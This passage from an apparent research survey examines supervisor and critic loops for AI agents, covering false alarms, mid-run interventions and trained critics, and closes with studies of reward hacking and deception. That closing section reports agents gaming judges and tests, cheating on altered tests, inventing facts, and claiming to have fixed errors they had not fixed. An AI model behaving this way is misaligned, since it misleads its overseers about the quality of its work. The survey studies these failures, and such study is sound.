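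False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a fresh conversation. In the completed experiments with this version, they broke a working test between 3.5% and 11.4% of the time. Opus 5.5 completed 69 of 100 chains alone and 76 with a perfect supervisor, but only 67 when the supervisor also rejected half of the model's correct work. A fresh conversation seems to hurt because the agent has to work out what the code was meant to do before it can tell that nothing is wrong.

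Real supervisors would probably do worse than this simulated one. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct code and missed 40% of wrong code, so a loop using it would suffer frequent false alarms and benefit much less from catching errors. The simulated supervisor also gave no reasons for its false alarms. A detailed critique of a nonexistent mistake might persuade an agent to make more damaging changes, but the experiment didn't test this.

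### Rescuing failing runs and disrupting sound ones

Intervening mid-run has the same trade-off. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Intervention Paradox* with a simpler version of the one-round formula that combines detection and correction into a single rate. *R* is the share of otherwise failing runs that succeed with a supervisor, and *D* is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with one. Intervention helps only when the share of runs that fail without a supervisor is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*).

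Vasudev and colleagues estimated the rates in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The worker, Qwen3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks. Interventions turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and 56% of the successful runs into failures. At these rates, interventions break even when the worker fails 82% of the time, and the formula gives a gain of about 5 points at the pilot's 89%. For a worker that failed only half the time, the same rates would produce a loss of 22 points.

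Vasudev and colleagues used as their supervisor a small model trained to predict whether a run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen example from a failing run a higher risk score than one from a successful run 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the worker's last action and let the worker try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. They tested both methods with and without a correction for overconfidence in the predictions, and the table shows the range of success rates across these four versions.

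| Worker and benchmark | Worker alone | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

The supervisor was very good at predicting failure, but it never improved results on HotpotQA, and it lowered all three workers' scores on the GAIA research tasks. Qwen solved 51.0% of the HotpotQA questions when the supervisor chose when to intervene, and 49.0% when the system intervened equally often at random times. With 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

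The training labels may help explain why. Each step was labeled with its run's final outcome, so the supervisor learned to recognize runs that would fail, but not which action to change or whether a change would help.

On HotpotQA, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the worker already had the right answer. After the system undid an action, the worker often gave up that answer and began an unnecessary search, which could lead to more interventions. Delaying interventions until after the fifth step brought Qwen's score to 53.0%, still below the 57.0% it scored without a supervisor.

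More informative feedback had mixed effects. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with a short explanation of what was wrong with the action, written by the same model that served as the worker. Qwen's score on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Both models still scored lower than they did as workers alone. This suggests that an explanation can make a badly timed intervention worse, although a stronger model might have written more useful explanations.

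Even with perfect prediction of which runs would fail, intervening only in those runs would have raised the three workers' HotpotQA scores by only 4 to 8 points. Picking the better of two complete runs with a perfect selector would have raised them by 7 to 11. When an outside check can recognize the right answer, a second full attempt may therefore be a better use of computation than interrupting the first. These upper limits apply only to the simple interventions in the study, and better advice could raise them.

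The estimates of *R* and *D* also include chance, because a worker's results vary from run to run. Some failures would become successes, and some successes failures, without any intervention. *D* is especially uncertain in the ALFWorld pilot because so few of the original runs succeeded. The break-even rate from a small pilot is therefore only a rough guide to whether to add a supervisor.

### Replaying a run with one action changed

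ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, handles luck better because it compares two continuations from the same point in a run. Its workers are small models doing office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, chooses a step and replaces the worker's action there with another. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the worker continue alone. It repeats this five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is

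$$\text{causal repair}=\text{success rate with the new action}-\text{success rate with the original action}.$$

The second term is the placebo. It removes successes that the worker would have achieved just by having another go from that point.

In one run, the worker issued a series of refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven diagnosing models replaced the email with a complete one, and the worker then finished the task correctly in all five continuations. It succeeded in only one of five with the original email, so the correction scored 80 points. Another model changed the last refund from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. The worker then failed in all five continuations, but it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated the original refund, so this correction scored −60 points.

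Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, choosing cases where the worker failed repeatedly and seldom recovered on its own. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest was +32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single well-chosen action can therefore rescue many of these runs.

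The diagnosing models could not write a critique. Their instructions included "You cannot talk to the agent", and the program removed or shortened any free text in the new action. In some cases, the diagnosing model did the worker's job, for example by issuing the right refund, and these actions scored 46.5 points on average. In others, it made the worker open a document or look up an order it had skipped, and these averaged 41.1. The second kind is closer to feedback, because the worker still has to use the new information. The two averages come from different failures, so they don't show which approach is better.

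The researchers then made the task more realistic by having a supervisor watch each run live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the worker proceed or replace the action. It could intervene at most once per run and didn't know whether the run would succeed. The test included the same 62 failures and 25 successful runs. The table shows each supervisor's average causal repair on the failures and how many of the successful runs it interrupted.

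| Supervisor | Diagnosis after the run | Intervention during the run | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to act during the run than when it read the finished run (95% interval 5 to 23). The three other models that did both tasks showed no clear change. Sol tended to intervene too early. In 40% of the failures, it stepped in before the point it had identified when reading the finished run. Most of its interventions (81%) made the worker read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker then had to make the important decision without help and could repeat its mistake. Sol also wrote the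 least at each decision, about 1,000 tokens on average, compared with 5,900 for Gemini and 8,700 for DeepSeek. These differences could explain the drop, but the experiment doesn't show which of them caused it.

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most successful ones alone, which is far better than the code reviewers did in BOBA-Bench. The shop has written policies and exact records, so a supervisor can often check an action against documents the worker has opened. The worker's identity could also have given the outcome away, because 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger model that produced none of the failures. Canale and Soulis checked for this by adding successful runs from the weaker workers. The supervisors raised fewer false alarms on these runs, so they were probably judging the run itself.

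False alarms did almost no harm in this test. The average effect of each supervisor's interventions on the successful runs was between 0 and +0.8 points. But Canale and Soulis had kept only successes that the worker could repeat at least 80% of the time after a restart. Interventions might more easily disrupt a worker that can barely manage a task, as Vasudev and colleagues found with MiniMax. Canale and Soulis also subtracted 5 points for every intervention as a penalty for interrupting, and the net scores over all 87 runs were still positive, from +18.1 for Sol to +29.1 for Gemini. However, more than two-thirds of those runs were failures, so the supervisors had many more chances to help than they would with a reliable worker.

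### Written advice during a run

A supervisor can intervene in a run without writing to the worker. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to discard a software agent's poor actions as it works. It reports substantial gains for small models, but these come from new training methods combined with step selection. The results are therefore weak evidence about the value of intervening, and they don't test critique.

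*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) is closer to a supervised retry loop, except that the advice arrives before the attempt is over. Its supervisor assigns a task to a worker. During the task, the worker can report progress or pause to ask a question, and the supervisor can read part of the worker's trace, send guidance for its next turn, or stop the worker and start another. Both roles use the same model, so the supervisor's advantage has to come from its separate view of the work.

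The table compares PILOT with Pi, the single-agent system it extends. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, and the two SWE-bench collections contain software problems from real projects. Each score is an average of two runs.

| Model and benchmark | Pi | PILOT |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66.9% | 71.3% |
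| GLM-5.1, SWE-bench Pro | 51.8% | 54.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, SWE-bench Pro | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| GLM-5.1, SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8% | 71.6% |
| Kimi K2.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.9% | 73.7% |

PILOT did better in five of the six comparisons. To find out how much the advice contributed, the researchers read the traces of the successful Terminal-Bench runs. They credited the supervisor only if it had identified a specific problem, the worker or its replacement had followed the advice, and doing so had led to success. By this standard, advice helped in 2.3% of the successful runs with GLM and 10.6% with Kimi. None of those runs were on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the shares rose to 6.1% and 19.7%.

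For GLM, these figures suggest that advice accounted for only a small part of the improvement. If it helped in 2.3% of successes and the success rate was 71.9%, it explains at most about 1.7 percentage points of the 6.2-point gain over Pi. The rest may come from chance, extra computation, or dividing the work between separate conversations. For Kimi, the same calculation gives 7.6 points, more than the whole 4.4-point gain. Some of those runs might have succeeded without advice, or the supervisor may have caused failures elsewhere that offset part of the benefit.

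In one of the paper's two examples of useful advice, the worker had to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. It spent over twenty minutes adjusting its own design and testing it against made-up opponents, with little progress. The supervisor told it to "change strategy completely", find a published program and test it against the actual opponents. The worker then adapted a classic program and met every required win rate.

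In the other example, the worker had to split a neural-network calculation across several processors and add up the results. It added a constant term on every processor, so the total included that term several times. The supervisor pointed out the error and said to add the term once, after combining the results. The worker agreed and changed the code. The program needed another, unrelated repair before it passed all its tests.

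Both are good examples of targeted feedback, and in the first, the worker might well have repeated the same unproductive approach on a blind retry. But the researchers chose both from successful runs, and they don't count how often the supervisor redirected a worker that was already on the right path.

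## Studies that train the critic or the worker

Most of the supervisors and workers described so far had no special training for their roles. The supervisors approved wrong work and raised false alarms, and the workers often ignored good advice. Training might change this behavior. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates feedback that improves a single attempt from feedback that developers train into a model's weights, where it affects all later tasks. Researchers have tried both, by training critics to write better feedback and by using critiques to train workers.

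Most of these studies use reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Rewarding a critic for the worker's next answer

A simple way to reward a critique is to check whether it leads the worker to a correct answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL. The worker and critic both started as the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic was trained.

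The critic first learned by imitation. Xie and colleagues ran the worker's programs on tests, had the model write critiques with the results in view, and trained the critic to write the same critiques without the results. Reinforcement learning came next. The critic wrote a group of critiques of one program, and the worker revised the program separately under each. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The update used each critique's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

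$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

If one critique out of four leads to a working program, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

Once trained, the critic works without tests. The table shows its results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of 165 competitive programming problems. Xie and colleagues report fixes and regressions as shares of all problems. The table instead gives fixes as a share of the answers that were wrong at first and regressions as a share of those that were right, including answers the critic accepted, so the figures correspond to *sr* and *fb* in the one-round formula.

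| Critic | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Trained by imitation only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Trained with CTRL | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.8% | 4.2% | 0% |

After one revision, training the CTRL critic had helped as much as showing an untrained critic the test results. After five rounds, accuracy reached 16.2% with the CTRL critic and 9.2% with the untrained one. The regression rates are rough estimates because the worker initially solved only about 13 problems.

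Xie and colleagues compared criticism with independent attempts only in a simulation. If all the problems were equally hard, blind retries would fix 7.9% of the wrong answers they were used on, more than the critic's 5.1%. Real blind retries would fix fewer, but the study doesn't show how many. The untrained critic is a partial control, because it also gave the worker another attempt. The trained critic's gain over the untrained one must come from better advice, better verdicts on which programs to revise, or both.

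Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that a critic rewarded only for the worker's revision got better at judging either right or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind. When the critic received a reward of 1 for every right revision, it spoiled fewer right answers but made little progress at fixing wrong ones. When it received 1 for turning a wrong answer right and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, it fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones.

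To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it when its verdict on the original answer matched the answer key. In the second, they rewarded it for each correct revision and also for a correct verdict, and penalized it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

With 7-billion-parameter models as worker and critic, a critic trained with Critique-RL raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%. A critic trained with CTRL raised it to 53.9%. The Critique-RL critic's verdicts were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the CTRL critic. The main results give the net gain, but not how often retries corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

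Xi and colleagues also compared criticism with majority voting. For the voting, they trained a worker with reinforcement learning, without a critic, and took its most common answer over several attempts.

| Method | Texts written per question | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Directly trained worker, one answer | 1 | 49.8% |
| Directly trained worker, vote over 3 answers | 3 | 52.4% |
| Directly trained worker, vote over 12 answers | 12 | 56.8% |
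| Answer, critique and revision | 3 | 58.4% |
| Vote over 4 revised answers | 12 | 65.9% |

This is good evidence that a trained critic can be a better use of computation than more attempts, although the comparison counts texts rather than tokens, and a critique may be longer than an answer. The comparison also leaves out blind retries that use the trained critic's verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the written advice. If the critic correctly judged 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, and all questions were equally hard, one blind retry would raise the original worker's accuracy from 45.7% to about 63%. The real figure would be lower, possibly below 58.4%.

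Some of the Critique-RL critic's advantage probably came from better feedback, not just better verdicts on which answers to revise. When an answer key made those decisions instead, the critic still led to higher accuracy than the others.

### Training the worker to revise

A worker can also learn to correct itself without a critic. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The worker answers a problem, receives a standard instruction to correct any error, and answers again. The instruction doesn't indicate whether the first answer was wrong.

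Rewarding right answers isn't enough to teach this. The worker can do just as well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it soon stopped changing its answers. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the worker if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

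$$\text{bonus}=\alpha\times(\text{reward of second answer}-\text{reward of first answer}).$$

With α set to 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 to the usual reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The last two columns again show fix and regression rates, calculated from shares of all problems.

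| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitation of wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Most of SCoRe's net improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. A model trained on single answers scored 61.8% on its first attempt. Learning to revise added 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but required generating a second answer.

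Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. Both methods used the SCoRe model, so the comparison doesn't include a model trained only to write good first answers.

### Using written critiques to train the worker

Later methods use critiques during training. One reason is that a model learns little from ordinary reinforcement learning when all its attempts at a question fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions after reinforcement learning. They then showed the model its failed answers with one of three messages. A failure notice led to a right answer on 7.1% of these questions, a notice that included the correct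 answer on 6.9%, and a model's step-by-step critique on 55.4%.

The critique clearly helped a lot, although some critiques may have contained part of the solution. It is strange that the worker did poorly when the message included the correct answer, since it could have copied that answer. Perhaps this worker made little use of short messages, in which case the failure notice is a weak control. The study also did not include a blind retry.

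Critique-GRPO uses such critiques to train the worker. The worker writes several answers, and a reward system scores and criticises them. If all are wrong, the worker revises each one with its critique in view. The update uses the first answers and some of the revisions, choosing correct revisions first. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the worker would have been unlikely to choose. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average first-attempt score on eight reasoning benchmarks was about 4.5 points higher than with the same kind of training without critiques.

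*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a worker that no longer needs the critic. The worker was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. In the paper's first method, *self-distillation*, the worker answers, reads the critique and revises. The update then trains it to produce the revision from the question alone. Each revision is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If 20% of the first answers were right, a right revision gets a weight of +0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would give them all a weight of zero, and so no training signal, when the critique had made them all right.

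In the second method, *feedback modelling*, the worker also learns to predict what the critic will write. The table shows the quality of the worker's first answers after training, with no critic present.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH, trained on the DAPO problem set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
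| MATH, trained on the DeepMath problem set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

These scores don't include any gain from retrying, because the worker gets only one attempt at test time. Song and colleagues also replaced the critique during self-distillation with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. Results were worse on both benchmarks tested, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a large model was teaching a small one, and the main comparison doesn't include training the worker on the large model's own solutions, which might have worked just as well.

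*MapCoder-Lite*, a programming system by Lee, Cho and Choi (2025), uses a supervisor only to prepare training examples. Its agents, all built on one 7-billion-parameter model, find a suitable algorithm, plan a solution, write the program and debug it. To collect examples, the small model first attempts a problem, stopping once it has written a program. If the program fails its tests, the supervisor, the much larger DeepSeek-V3, reads the full trace and the test results. It identifies the agent mainly responsible and gives that agent short feedback, and only that agent retries. If the new program passes, the plan and program become training examples. The examples omit the feedback because the finished system runs without a supervisor.

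In a test without the debugging agent, the system solved 11.3% of 106 competitive programming problems before training. Training on examples from large models raised this to 18.9%. Replacing the planning and coding examples with supervisor-corrected ones raised it to 22.6%, a gain of four problems. With debugging, the complete method raised accuracy from 13.2% to 28.3%. The feedback may not be the reason for the four-problem gain, because the supervisor-corrected examples were also in the small model's own words, which may be easier for it to imitate. Letting the small model retry without feedback until it passed would also have produced examples in its own words, but the comparison doesn't include training on those.

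### Training the worker and critic together

If only the worker improves, its critic may no longer detect its mistakes. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, trained both the worker and the critic with a method called DPSDP. After initial training on a stronger model's feedback and revisions, the worker writes an answer, the critic comments and the worker revises. The program collects several alternatives at each step. It scores an answer by whether it is right, and a critique by whether a revision written in response is right. It then pairs successful alternatives with unsuccessful ones and trains each model to prefer the successful ones.

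On MATH 500, a subset of MATH, Ministral-based models scored 58.2% with their first answer and 63.2% with a majority vote over five successive answers. Scores rose from 55.8% to 58.4% for Llama and from 60.4% to 62.0% for Qwen. Because these results compare five answers, with critiques between them, to a single answer, voting alone could explain much of the gain. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, a vote over four independent answers raised the directly trained worker's accuracy by 3.7 points. Yuan and Xie don't give fix and regression rates with these results, but they note that few answers changed between right and wrong after the first turn.

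DPSDP needs an answer key, which doesn't help with mathematical proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and theirs.

This reward has a loophole, because the verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist. A worker that tried to correct invented faults could easily damage a good argument. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with invented faults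 no longer received the full reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But those ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

The worker had to write a proof and then assess it in the same way. Leaving out a condition on format, its reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

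where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the worker's own score, and *m* is the rating of its self-assessment. A worker that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns nothing. If it admits that the proof is worthless and describes the faults accurately, it can earn 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Shao and colleagues added this incentive because the worker tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

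As the worker improved, the verifier needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. The proof received a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling.

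Experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and could write 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, or 8,192 in all. In a smaller test on 31 olympiad-level problems, average proof quality rose as the worker made up to seven revisions, though the system's own verifier did the grading. Shao and colleagues don't report fix or regression rates for either test or compare revision with an equal number of independent proofs, so the results don't show how much of the system's success came from criticism.

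### Other workers and tasks without an answer key

A trained critic would be more useful if it could also help workers it hadn't trained with. Xie and colleagues tested this with CTRL, and Xi and colleagues tested it with Critique-RL. The table compares each critic with a version that had no reinforcement learning, which is the untrained model for CTRL and a critic trained by imitation for Critique-RL.

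| Critic and new worker | Benchmark | Worker alone | Critic without reinforcement learning | Fully trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| CTRL, GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| CTRL, GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Critique-RL, Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Critique-RL, Qwen2.5-72B | TheoremQA | 21.4% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
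| Critique-RL, a 7B reasoning model | MATH-500 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Critique-RL, a 7B reasoning model | TheoremQA | 21.6% | 29.8% | 30.4% |

The trained critics helped in every row, so some of their skill transfers, even to stronger workers. But the gains are mostly small, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the untrained critic did better. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level science and finance as well as maths, the reasoning model gained nearly 9 points, but almost all of that gain already appeared with the imitation-trained critic.

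On tasks without an answer key, another model has to supply the reward. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a model trained to score text. The summaries averaged 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. The same model supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the gain from training could partly reflect the critic learning to raise that model's scores without improving the summaries.

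Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Their critic and worker were both versions of Qwen3-8B. A larger model read the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision, and scored the critique from 1 to 10. A critique scored well only if it identified a real weakness, the worker followed it, and that aspect of the writing improved. This avoids rewarding a critique when the worker ignored it and improved the draft in some other way.

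The researchers then gave the worker different feedback on the same drafts for WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. The first drafts scored 72.3 on average.

| Feedback | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | +1.49 |
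| The trained 8-billion-parameter critic | +2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain would have come from a second pass with no useful feedback. The rest depended on comments about that particular draft, which is clear evidence that targeted feedback helps on an open-ended task. The experiment didn't include a comparison with writing a fresh draft and keeping the better of the two.

Kim and colleagues also trained the worker on the revisions, and its first drafts then scored 76.0. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human judges preferred this worker's drafts in 35 cases, called 7 ties, and in 7 preferred drafts from a worker trained with the larger critic's feedback, so the improvement wasn't limited to automatic scores.

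The best critic for this worker was the one trained with it. Drafts improved by 3.6 points with that critic, by 2.8 with a critic trained for a 4-billion-parameter worker from the same family, and by 2.3 with one trained for a smaller Llama model. When Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and the worker, the score rose further, from 76.0 to 76.7.

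## Experiments on workers that satisfy the supervisor but not the task

A retry loop can raise the supervisor's approval without improving the work, because the worker can learn from each rejection something about what the supervisor notices. Suppose a supervisor rejects a market report because one claim has no citation. The worker could find a source, remove the claim, or add a citation that doesn't support it. If the supervisor never opens the sources, all three versions pass, and the last takes the least effort. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the supervisor would also accept a bad citation added by mistake.

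Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They first studied it in reinforcement learning, but in a retry loop only the feedback and the stopping rule push the worker toward it.

### Essays that improved only for the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a worker can satisfy its supervisor but not the task even when neither is trained during the process. The researchers started with 23 college application essays and had GPT-3.5 play both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human readers also scored each version, without seeing the other versions of the same essay.

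The judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Readers agreed with the judge about steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, their scores levelled off after one round or declined in the last few. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge read each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. This is evidence against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that the author and judge shared the same weaknesses and drifted towards writing that both misjudged, because the same model wasn't misled when it saw only the essays. The judge may instead have given the essays credit for following its advice. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the judge's and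 readers' scores also shrank when the judge saw three earlier rounds and the author saw only one. With 23 essays per condition, these comparisons are rough.

### Later tests with a hidden measure of quality

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen models on school maths problems to win the approval of a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that this training produced. This is an extreme case, because training applies much more pressure than a few retries and the workers had little room to reason, but it shows that adding judges from other families is not enough.

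*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case closer to a retry loop. A program repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a model judge's score. The judge favored certain technical terms, so the program learned to surround every explanation with meaningless stock phrases containing them, and the score rose. The designers had also overestimated the judge, which matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set they used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set.

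Tests can have the same problem as model judges. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and raised success on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Retries are a better trade than they appear from these figures, because most real tasks are possible. But once a worker finds an exploit, it can last for many rounds. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' public scores with private ones, warns that later rounds often build on the exploit.

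### Deception over a series of tasks

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a worker that reported to the same supervisor throughout a long project. The worker completed 14 connected tasks for a fictional start-up, from analysing user research to planning a launch, with up to three attempts at each. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding, added pressure. After each attempt, the supervisor (GPT-5-mini) wrote feedback and updated its trust in the worker and its satisfaction with the work, both on a scale from −1 to 1. A task was complete when satisfaction exceeded 0.2.

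After the project ended, GPT-5 read the whole record and marked each round as deceptive or not. It looked for invented facts, hidden problems and evasive answers, and was instructed to mark a round as deceptive only if an intent to mislead was plausible. Its verdicts agreed substantially with those of three human experts on 155 rounds (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows averages over 20 runs for six of the 11 models.

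| Worker | Rounds marked deceptive | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the supervisor placed less trust in models with higher deception rates. This is partly because it was instructed to lower its trust when it detected deception. The exceptions are more worrying for a retry loop. The supervisor trusted o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, although o3 had nearly twice the deception rate. Its average satisfaction with gpt-oss-120b was also high enough to pass the work, although the auditor marked that model as deceptive in three rounds out of four.

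In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round whenever it cited a document. Gemini kept citing incorrectly but began to claim that it had "internalized the requirements". A supervisor that checked only whether the worker had acknowledged the criticism would have accepted the response.

Models that needed more attempts also had higher deception rates (a correlation of 0.72), but this doesn't show that feedback causes deception. Weaker models fail more often, which leads to more rounds, and they may also invent more facts. The study has no condition without feedback that could separate these explanations. Deception is also hard to tell from ordinary error using only a worker's output. The auditor counted it as deception when a worker presented outside information as coming from the project's files, which a confused model might do by accident. All 11 models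 date from 2025 or earlier.

### Cheating that survives rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents still cheated under a supervisor that caught nearly every cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total and preregistered the design and main analysis of each experiment. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

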